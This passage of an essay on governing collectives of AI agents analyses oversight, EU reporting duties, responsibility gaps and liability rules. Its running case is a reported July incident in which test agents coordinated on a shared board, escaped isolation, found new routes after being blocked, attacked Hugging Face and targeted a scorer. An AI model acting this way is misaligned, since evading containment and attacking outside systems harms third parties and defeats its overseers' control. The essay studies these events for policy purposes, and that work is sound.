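An overseer can make some useful predictions without attributing aims to a collective. OpenAI found that an agent's chance of joining the board and the attack could rise with how difficult its task was and how much it reasoned. An overseer could use those two measurements to decide which agents to watch. OpenAI also reports that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. These are OpenAI's own tests, and it calls some of them preliminary, but the result suggests that an overseer can sometimes change a collective's behaviour by changing its set-up, while knowing little about its aims.

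Predictions based on a collective's apparent aims can also be wrong. Hugging Face inferred that the attacker was after the test's models, datasets and solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. Moving the solutions elsewhere would therefore probably not have stopped the attack. The best protection is to make each prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "if we close this channel, at least half of these agents will be using another one within 48 hours". Stronger tests would be possible if, as METR proposes, outside investigators could rerun the models in similar situations and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see what changes.

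### Deterring a collective

A threat works only if something responds to it. Developers respond to fines, and a regulator can fine a developer without deciding whether the collective is an agent. Individual agents may also respond to threats. In July, fear of the imagined scorer discouraged many agents from simply submitting the flags they had worked out, although nobody had decided whether they formed a group agent. The same fear also led to the attack, so anyone who designs a penalty for agents has to predict both kinds of effect.

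Deterring the collective as a whole is harder. A channel's operator could announce that it will close the channel for a week after an attack by any agent on it. The agents may then stop one another from attacking, if they need the channel and have a working veto. But if they ignore one another's vetoes, as they sometimes did in July, the threat will achieve little and the closure will also punish the owners of harmless agents. The operator therefore has to know how well the agents can restrain one another. This is close to asking whether they form a group agent, since a group agent needs control over its members, but the operator can test for restraint directly by imposing a small penalty first and seeing whether the agents change how they treat offenders.

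To justify the closure by claiming that the collective deserves it, the operator needs a verdict on whether the collective is an agent. A penalty meant only to change behaviour needs no such claim. It still has to be fair to the people who lose a week's service, but judging that does not require a view about the agents.

### Whether a verdict would have changed the response in July

The measures that OpenAI and Hugging Face took give a rough check on the table of tasks.

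| Measure | Result | What would have improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue | By 29 June agents could run their own code in the repository | Predicting that agents would use what they shared to extend their access |
| 5–6 July: OpenAI rebuilt the repository and blocked known routes | Agents got out another way on 8 July | Predicting that they would look for other routes |
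| 13 July: Hugging Face cut off the agents' access | Agents found that their credentials no longer worked | Knowing who ran the agents, so that someone could stop them |
| 20 July: OpenAI blocked the test and cut off its network access | The test could no longer run | Tracing the agents to OpenAI sooner |
| 23 July: OpenAI reported the research model's family shut down | It found one more version on 29 July | A complete list of versions |

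Hugging Face's success on 13 July is hard to judge because many of the attackers had already stopped. Some of the remaining agents did not realise that anyone had shut them out. One blamed an error on an overloaded service and decided to wait.

In each case, better information about the boundary or a better prediction would have helped. The decision of 27 June is the best case for needing a verdict on agency. If someone had convinced the staff that the agents had become a group agent, they would probably have stopped the test, because a group agent can pool information and keep pursuing a goal. But the staff could have found out that the agents were sharing information by reading the board, and a rule could have required them to stop any test in which supposedly isolated agents communicate.

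A verdict on group agency might also have done harm. An expert who looked at the earlier boards in June could reasonably have said that the agents were not a group agent, since they shared fewer rules than the July agents. Staff might have taken that as reassurance. But agents can break into a company without forming a group agent, so a finding that no group agent exists is a poor reason to let a dangerous test continue.

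### European duties to monitor and report

The European Union's AI Act assigns oversight to companies regardless of whether their systems are agents. It distinguishes providers from deployers, who use an AI system in their own work. DLA Piper (2025) describes providers broadly as organisations that develop AI systems, have others develop them, or substantially modify them. Of the four articles that cover most of the relevant duties, three apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that help run critical infrastructure. The fourth, Article 55, applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

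| Article | Who has the duty | Main duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system, keep its logs, suspend use if it poses a serious risk, and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from attack, and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
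| 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The later dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems and the 2028 date to those inside products. The online guide to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 for the reporting duty. Since that duty covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

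These duties match several of the tasks above. Deployers record and isolate, and providers monitor and notify. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems, where relevant. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists early detection and quick action among the aims of Article 73. Neither aim requires deciding whether a collective is an agent.

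Harms that span several providers are harder to handle. *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between "the AI system" and the incident, and generally within 15 days. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes one system and one cause. They cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose, although nobody had told the algorithms to coordinate. An investigator who examined any single algorithm might have found nothing wrong.

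Suppose agents from three providers together cause a power cut. Each provider thinks there is a 30% chance that its own system contributed, and none considers that high enough to report. If the three chances are independent, the chance that at least one system contributed is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Anyone with all three estimates would have good reason to investigate, but no authority receives any of them. The Act counts incidents that a system indirectly leads to, so a cautious provider might report anyway, but one that prefers not to could argue that the others' systems were the real cause.

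Fernández Ashman and colleagues raise the related problem of harms that build up from many small events. They cite a cyberattack in which the attackers divided their work into innocent-looking tasks, so the AI system carrying them out was never given the whole plan. No single task was clearly a reportable incident. They also object that the draft guidance gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report what they notice. This gap would matter a great deal for a collective, because an outsider may see the combined effect before any provider does.

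The duties may not cover some parties at all. A company that only runs a channel is usually neither the provider nor the deployer of the agents on it, though it may be the first to see them organise. The July attack would also have fit Article 73 poorly, since a hacking test inside a laboratory is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The Act generally exempts research on models that are not yet on the market, which would seem to cover OpenAI's research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so a regulator might argue that Article 55 applied to its smaller part in the attack.

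The Omnibus may help a little with incidents that span companies. The law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, notes that providers of high-risk systems under the European AI Office's exclusive competence must now report serious incidents directly to that office. Staff there could match two providers' reports of the same power cut, but only if each provider had decided that its own systems were probably involved.

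A rule for collectives could instead apply when agents on a shared channel appear to have contributed to a serious incident. Every provider with agents on the channel at the time would have to report which agents it had there, what they sent and received, and whether they are still running. The channel's operator would also have to report. The providers could answer from their logs within a day or two, before anyone knew which system had caused the harm.

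## Whether remedy can do without blame

Goodin, Miller and Young all allow that a party can have a duty to repair a harm without being to blame for it. A critic can answer that people often do such work only because they fear blame. A rule requiring every provider on a channel to report on its agents, for example, would achieve little if a provider could ignore it without being blamed. The same is true of other remedial duties.

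A company may deserve blame for a harm or, later, for failing to repair it. People who want remedy without blame usually mean only that repair should not have to wait for a decision about who was to blame for the harm.

### What blame does for victims and the public

Blame can deter a company in ways that having to pay for damage does not. Suppose a company saves $500,000 a year by not checking what its agents send one another, and expects to pay $300,000 a year for the damage. If payment is all it has to fear, it will pay and keep the other $200,000. An economist might accept that if the payments covered every loss, but money can't make up for a death in a hospital whose computers the agents shut down. A company blamed for a death may also lose customers, staff and the trust of regulators.

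Blame also satisfies a desire that compensation does not. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) argues that when something causes harm, people look for a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more harm. The robots don't deserve punishment because they lack the necessary mental capacities, and their makers often won't deserve it either, because they neither intended the behaviour nor recklessly ignored the risk of it. People will therefore want to punish someone but find nobody who deserves it, a mismatch Danaher calls the retribution gap.

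His evidence for the desire comes from psychology and anthropology. People readily see an agent behind events, punishment exists in every human society, and in experiments people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites research by Carlsmith and Darley showing that people may say they favour deterrence but in practice punish according to how blameworthy the offender is. Fining an organisation may not satisfy this desire. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as the banks.

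An AI collective would probably widen the gap. Danaher points out that large teams build sophisticated robots, so any blame they deserve is spread thinly over many people. If agents from twenty companies do harm together, the blame is spread over twenty such teams.

Danaher accepts that the law can close what he calls compensation gaps by making firms pay without proof of fault or by setting up insurance funds. He worries about what people might do if their anger has no proper target. They may punish a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. Manufacturers could also exploit the anger. He cites one study in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and another in which they held robots more responsible the more human they looked. A company might therefore make its robots look human to draw blame away from itself. AI agents that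 write to one another like colleagues could also draw blame away from a company, without anyone planning it.

Danaher admits that someone who believes in retribution need not see the retribution gap as unjust, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and challenges retributive intuitions themselves, by trying to explain where they come from in a way that gives us less reason to trust them. But victims may stay angry even after reading a good argument of this kind, so a government would still have to deal with the social risks Danaher describes.

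Victims may also want someone to acknowledge what happened. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how they can make sense of a harm for which nobody is responsible, and gives reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude an important part in this. Some forms of acknowledgement do not require blame. The man whose bonfire spread in a freak gust could apologise to his neighbour though he had done nothing wrong, and a company can explain how its agents came to attack someone whether or not it was at fault.

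Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate gaps in culpability from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They criticise "solutionism", the belief that new legal or technical tools are enough to solve the problem. A compensation fund could pay every victim of an AI collective without anyone explaining what happened, so a regulator who sets aside fault should also require a public account of the incident.

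### Blame for neglecting the repair

An easier objection to answer is that a duty is empty if nobody can be blamed for neglecting it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks hold that someone with a forward-looking responsibility becomes a candidate for praise or blame once the time for fulfilling it has passed. Suppose a company's agents join a harmful collective, which nobody could have foreseen. The company is not to blame for the harm when it comes to light on Monday. But if a regulator tells it that day to revoke the agents' credentials and it has done nothing by Friday, it is to blame for the delay.

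Blame for the delay is also much easier to establish than blame for the attack. The company knew what it had to do and had the means to do it, so nobody has to trace a decision through hundreds of agents. But this reply assumes that the company already had a duty to act on Monday. That duty needs another justification, such as the company's capacity or its links to the harm.

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) mentions two other responses to a responsibility gap. Tigard develops a forward-looking idea of corrective responsibility, which is about putting things right. Goetze uses "moral entanglement" to defend vicarious responsibility, which means answering for what someone or something else did. *Responsibility Before Freedom* takes a related view, that the users of an autonomous machine lend it their own right to act. A landlord would then answer for what his tenant-screening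 agent did on his behalf. This view is harder to apply when forty landlords' agents together produce a result that no landlord instructed them to produce, because it isn't clear whose right they were exercising.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that there are responsibility gaps, because they think it is incoherent for blame to be fitting when no human being can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if it is impossible to blame anyone, blame is not fitting.

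The argument works if a gap is defined that way, but people can describe the problem differently. Danaher's gap is between what people want and what anyone deserves, so it does not require blame to be fitting. List compares the blame available with the blame a person would deserve for the same act. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison an "anthropomorphic mistake". An artificial agent that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and we don't think blame is missing when a young child causes harm.

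They add that people often overlook someone who is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may have had too little control to avoid a crash, but while still sober he could have decided not to drive. The person indirectly to blame can also be someone other than the one who did the harm. In their example of an industrial plant, the safety officers and facility managers are to blame for an injury because they failed to put safeguards in place, which gives the workers running the machine an excuse. With an AI collective, the people indirectly to blame could be those who designed the test or approved its network connections.

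Sometimes nobody is to blame, as in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's example of a careful, sober driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. They think what matters is whether an agent exposes others to an unacceptable risk, and they say that such an agent has a control gap, an idea they first proposed in a 2023 paper. The gap can exist before any harm occurs, so there is no need to wait for a culprit before closing it. They list four ways to close it: give the artificial agent moral agency, provide meaningful human control, use safety engineering, or use social control.

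In July, the control gap opened well before the attack, when persistent agents given impossible tasks found that they could communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI could have closed it by isolating the agents properly, even if nobody was to blame for their behaviour until then.

The account still relies partly on blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain which risks are acceptable by saying that a blameless accident falls within the acceptable range. If we need to know whether an accident was blameless to decide whether the risk was acceptable, we still have to judge blame. A regulator could avoid this by setting the limit directly, for example at one unauthorised connection in 10,000 test runs. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".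 Separating questions of knowledge from questions of control would help here too, because better logs may show who made a mistake without giving anyone more control over the agents.

### An impossibility theorem about accountability

In a preprint, Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that no method of dividing responsibility among individuals can be legitimate once AI agents are autonomous enough. They consider groups of people and AI agents whose actions influence one another. A method gives each participant a share of responsibility for each type of outcome, and it is legitimate only if it satisfies four axioms.

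| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Anyone with a share must have had some causal effect on the outcome |
| Foreseeability bound | Nobody's share may exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant's share must reach a fixed minimum |
| Completeness | The shares must add up to 1 |

The theorem also rests on three assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would want and what it chooses from its own private information. A participant can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it can affect that outcome. When participants keep reacting to one another, their reactions get smaller until the group settles into one stable pattern.

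Finally, the group must contain a loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic model.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, nobody in the loop can foresee the result with a probability above 1 − *a*, because each participant's prediction depends on an agent whose reasoning is partly hidden. If the smallest loop has *n* members, then:

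total responsibility available ≤ *n* × (1 − *a*)

Completeness requires a total of 1, so the axioms conflict when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold the paper calls the Accountability Horizon.

For a loop of three, the threshold for *a* is about 0.667. The hospital example is well below it, at 0.175. A group of financial traders and trading agents has an *a* of 0.621, so its participants can together take up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137 of the responsibility, barely enough to cover all of it. If the trading agents become more autonomous and *a* rises to 0.7, each participant can take at most 0.3. Together they can take only 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. People outside the loop can't take it because they did not affect the outcome. More audits would help only if they made the agents less autonomous.

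The conclusion follows from the limit on foresight, but that limit is doubtful. Suppose agents in a test have attacked outside companies in nine of the last ten runs. Their operator could put the chance of another attack at about 90% without knowing what they are thinking. At an *a* of 0.7, the theorem would limit her to 30%. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that hidden reasoning restricts how much a participant's own information reveals about the outcome, but someone with little such information can still know how often the outcome happens. One of the bounds in their appendix includes this frequency, but the final formula leaves it out.

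The foreseeability bound also causes trouble in cases without AI. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have had only a 1% chance of hitting anyone on that journey. The bound would then limit her share to 1%, and almost all the responsibility might go unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate method always exists below their threshold, but to show this they assume that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1, which would be false in many rare accidents. Their experiments on 3,000 randomly generated systems do not settle the matter because, as they acknowledge, these test whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

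Even if the theorem is sound, it limits only accountability for outcomes, not remedial duties. Tibebu and Shemtaga define an accountability framework as shares of responsibility plus a "remedy function" that sets what each participant owes. None of the four axioms restricts the remedy function. Suppose the three members of the trading loop cause a loss of $1,000,000 when *a* is 0.7. If each pays only in proportion to its share, the victims receive at most $900,000. But a law could make any one member pay the full amount and let it recover part from the others, or an insurance fund could cover the rest.

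The theorem would affect remedy if someone insisted that nobody should have to pay for more than they could foresee. A company that objects to paying without fault takes a similar position. It could use the theorem to argue that nobody owes part of the bill, which would leave the victims to cover that part.

Tibebu and Shemtaga say people can avoid the conflict by making the agents less autonomous, accepting that some responsibility has no owner, or dropping the requirements about individual causation and foresight. They say the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. The theorem does not apply to loops that contain only AI agents, and the agents on the July board mostly interacted in such loops.

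### Being answerable for the lack of anyone answerable

*Higher-Order Responsibility* defines a party as responsible for a harm if it had an option that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. If nobody had such an option, there is a responsibility gap. Someone may still be responsible for the gap itself, which is called second-order responsibility.

In the paper's example, two factories are on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its waste, and factory B decides after seeing what A has done.

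| Factory A | Factory B | Fish | Responsible for the deaths | Responsible for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | Live | Nobody | No gap |
| Holds back | Dumps | Die | B | No gap |
| Dumps | Holds back | Die | Nobody | A |
| Dumps | Dumps | Die | Nobody | A |

If A dumps its waste, B can no longer save the fish, so B is not responsible for their deaths. By this definition A isn't responsible either, since B might have killed the fish even if A hadn't dumped its waste. But A could have made sure that B would be responsible for any deaths by not dumping, so A is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for them.

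Most people would blame A for killing the fish, so this gap is largely due to a narrow definition. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), another preprint, gives an example in which the same definition seems too broad. A driver brakes at a yellow light, and a lorry that is too heavy to stop hits him from behind. He could have avoided the crash by driving on, so under this definition he alone is responsible, even though he was trying to obey the law.

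Second-order responsibility makes better sense when assigning tasks is somebody's job. A conference committee member who fails to review an assigned paper is responsible for that failure, but if nobody was assigned the paper, the committee's chair is second-order responsible. Similarly, if a company's AI agents attack someone during a test and no member of staff had the authority to stop the test, the company should ask who was supposed to give someone that authority. OpenAI has promised to specify who may stop a run, which would make this question easier to answer next time.

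When each of *n* agents acts once, in a fixed order and knowing what the earlier ones did, someone is always responsible at some order up to *n*. With three factories, the first may be third-order responsible. This result does not cover agents on a message board, because they act many times and often at once. If two factories had to decide simultaneously, neither could guarantee that the fish would live.

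Having the parties decide in sequence doesn't always remove the gap at the first level either. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first and refuses, neither party had an option that would have guaranteed clemency. The board is second-order responsible, because its support would have left the decision to the governor. Requiring both a developer and a platform to approve an agent's suspension would create the same structure, which is a reason to let either suspend it alone.

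Nobody knows a fast general method for checking whether responsibility up to a given order closes every gap, and the problem gets harder as the order rises. For a collective of hundreds of agents, naming someone with the power to stop them would be more practical than analysing every possible sequence of actions.

### Three liability rules applied to the same facts

Courts have long made people pay for harm without finding them blameworthy. Suppose a wholesaler uses forty AI agents to buy stock. The agents start exchanging tips on a shared channel, and one day they all send requests to a supplier at once. Each request is harmless, but together they disable the supplier's ordering system for two days, at a cost of $400,000. The wholesaler had followed the developer's instructions and had no warning that this might happen.

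| Rule | What the supplier has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The wholesaler owed it a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, causing a foreseeable loss | The supplier receives nothing |
| Strict liability | The wholesaler's agents caused the loss | The wholesaler pays $400,000 |
| Employer's liability | A worker committed a legal wrong in the course of the job | Doubtful, even if the law treated agents as workers |

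Negligence is the closest of these rules to ordinary blame. If the wholesaler had seen its agents overload another supplier a week earlier and done nothing, the supplier would have a good claim. Danaher, drawing on the legal scholar Ryan Calo, explains that negligence claims may often fail because courts ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, and machines that learn can behave in ways their makers did not expect.

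Under strict liability, the supplier still has to identify whose agents caused the loss, which would be harder if the forty agents belonged to twenty firms. Lawmakers could impose joint and several liability, which makes each firm liable for the full amount and lets it recover contributions from the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this as a precedent for sharing responsibility.

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. But the rule normally requires a wrong by some employee, and in this example each agent sent only a harmless request. If forty human buyers had done the same, there might be no wrongful act for the wholesaler to be liable for. Employer's liability therefore suits a single agent that breaks into a computer better than a collective whose members do nothing wrong individually. Strict liability can cover both, because it depends only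 on what the agents caused.

Strict liability is fairer for compensation than for punishment. Danaher considers giving senior managers "command responsibility" for their robots, as military commanders have for their troops. The Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for his soldiers' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Many people still consider the case unjust. Danaher also fears that a very strict standard would discourage useful inventions. Command responsibility would also be difficult to apply to loose networks of developers who have no commander.

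Krook's preprint *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes some strict liability in criminal law. He imagines AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms to carry out parts of a crime. The workers might not know that they are helping with a crime, and the agent can't have criminal intent, so perhaps nobody is guilty. Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and add offences for knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards. He would also make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

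The offence of bypassing safeguards is easy to defend because it punishes something a person did knowingly. Strict criminal liability for the workers is harder to justify. A courier who delivers a parcel for an AI agent may not know what the agent's other workers are doing, and convicting her mainly because nobody else is available would come close to the scapegoating that Danaher fears.

### The legal debate after the July attack

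American law was unprepared for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, according to several law professors in the AFP report *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston said that OpenAI would be liable if one of its human employees had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but that for now the law treats an AI agent very differently. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah also doubted that courts are ready to treat a machine as they would a human wrongdoer.

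Calo, of the University of Washington, thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed because it would require the company to have been at least reckless. The experts saw more potential in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower. Tokson said some people favour strict liability when an agent breaks out and causes damage, while others would ask whether the company was negligent or the event was an unavoidable accident. He called the law "a bit unwritten" because nothing like this had happened before.

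OpenAI could cite the lack of precedent in its defence, but Calo warned that later defendants could not. He thought it should no longer be hard to prove that such an incident was foreseeable. This may soon matter for other companies, such as Anthropic, which revealed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three websites during tests.

The professors spoke before OpenAI published its technical report. The report's account of the warnings in May and June would help someone prove negligence. OpenAI could answer that foreseeing an improvised message board is not the same as foreseeing an attack on another company. A court would then have to decide how specific the foresight needs to be, which it would not have to do under strict liability.

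On 31 July, Delangue called for a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but said his own company, Hugging Face, would not take legal action "at this time".

### Whether strict liability would make firms hide incidents

If a company has to pay whenever its agents cause harm, it may prefer that nobody finds out. Suppose an incident would cost a company $400,000 in compensation, and there is a 25% chance that others will trace the harm to it if it keeps quiet. Disclosing costs $400,000, while staying silent costs $100,000 on average. To make disclosure the cheaper choice, a regulator would need an extra penalty for concealment. If *L* is the compensation and *q* is the chance of discovery, then:

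penalty needed > *L* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

Here the penalty would have to exceed $1,200,000. If better logs and agent identifiers raised the chance of discovery to 80%, just over $100,000 would be enough.

Strict liability makes concealment more tempting. Under a negligence rule, the victim might have only a 40% chance of proving fault, so disclosure would cost the company $160,000 on average. If the chance of discovery were still 25% and concealment did not affect the victim's chance of proving fault, a penalty above $480,000 would be enough to deter concealment.

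But a negligence rule gives companies a different reason for secrecy. Records of early warnings can prove that a company should have foreseen the harm, so it may avoid keeping them or asking staff what they noticed. Under strict liability, the company must pay regardless of what it knew, so it has less to fear from its records and more reason to use them to prevent the next incident.

Fear for its reputation can also be enough to keep a firm silent, even if it isn't trying to avoid strict liability, and blame makes that fear worse. If the report about DseWiki is right, OpenAI said nothing for weeks about agents that had taken over the site, at a time when, according to Weil and Tokson, the law on such agents was unsettled.

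Regulators could reduce the incentive to hide incidents by requiring insurance, so that disclosing one does not ruin a small firm, and by lowering any fine for companies that report quickly. They should not lower the compensation, because victims would then bear more of the loss themselves. The penalty for concealment can stay severe, since a company that hides an incident knows what it is doing and could have done otherwise. It can be blamed for the concealment even if nobody can say who was to blame for what the agents did.
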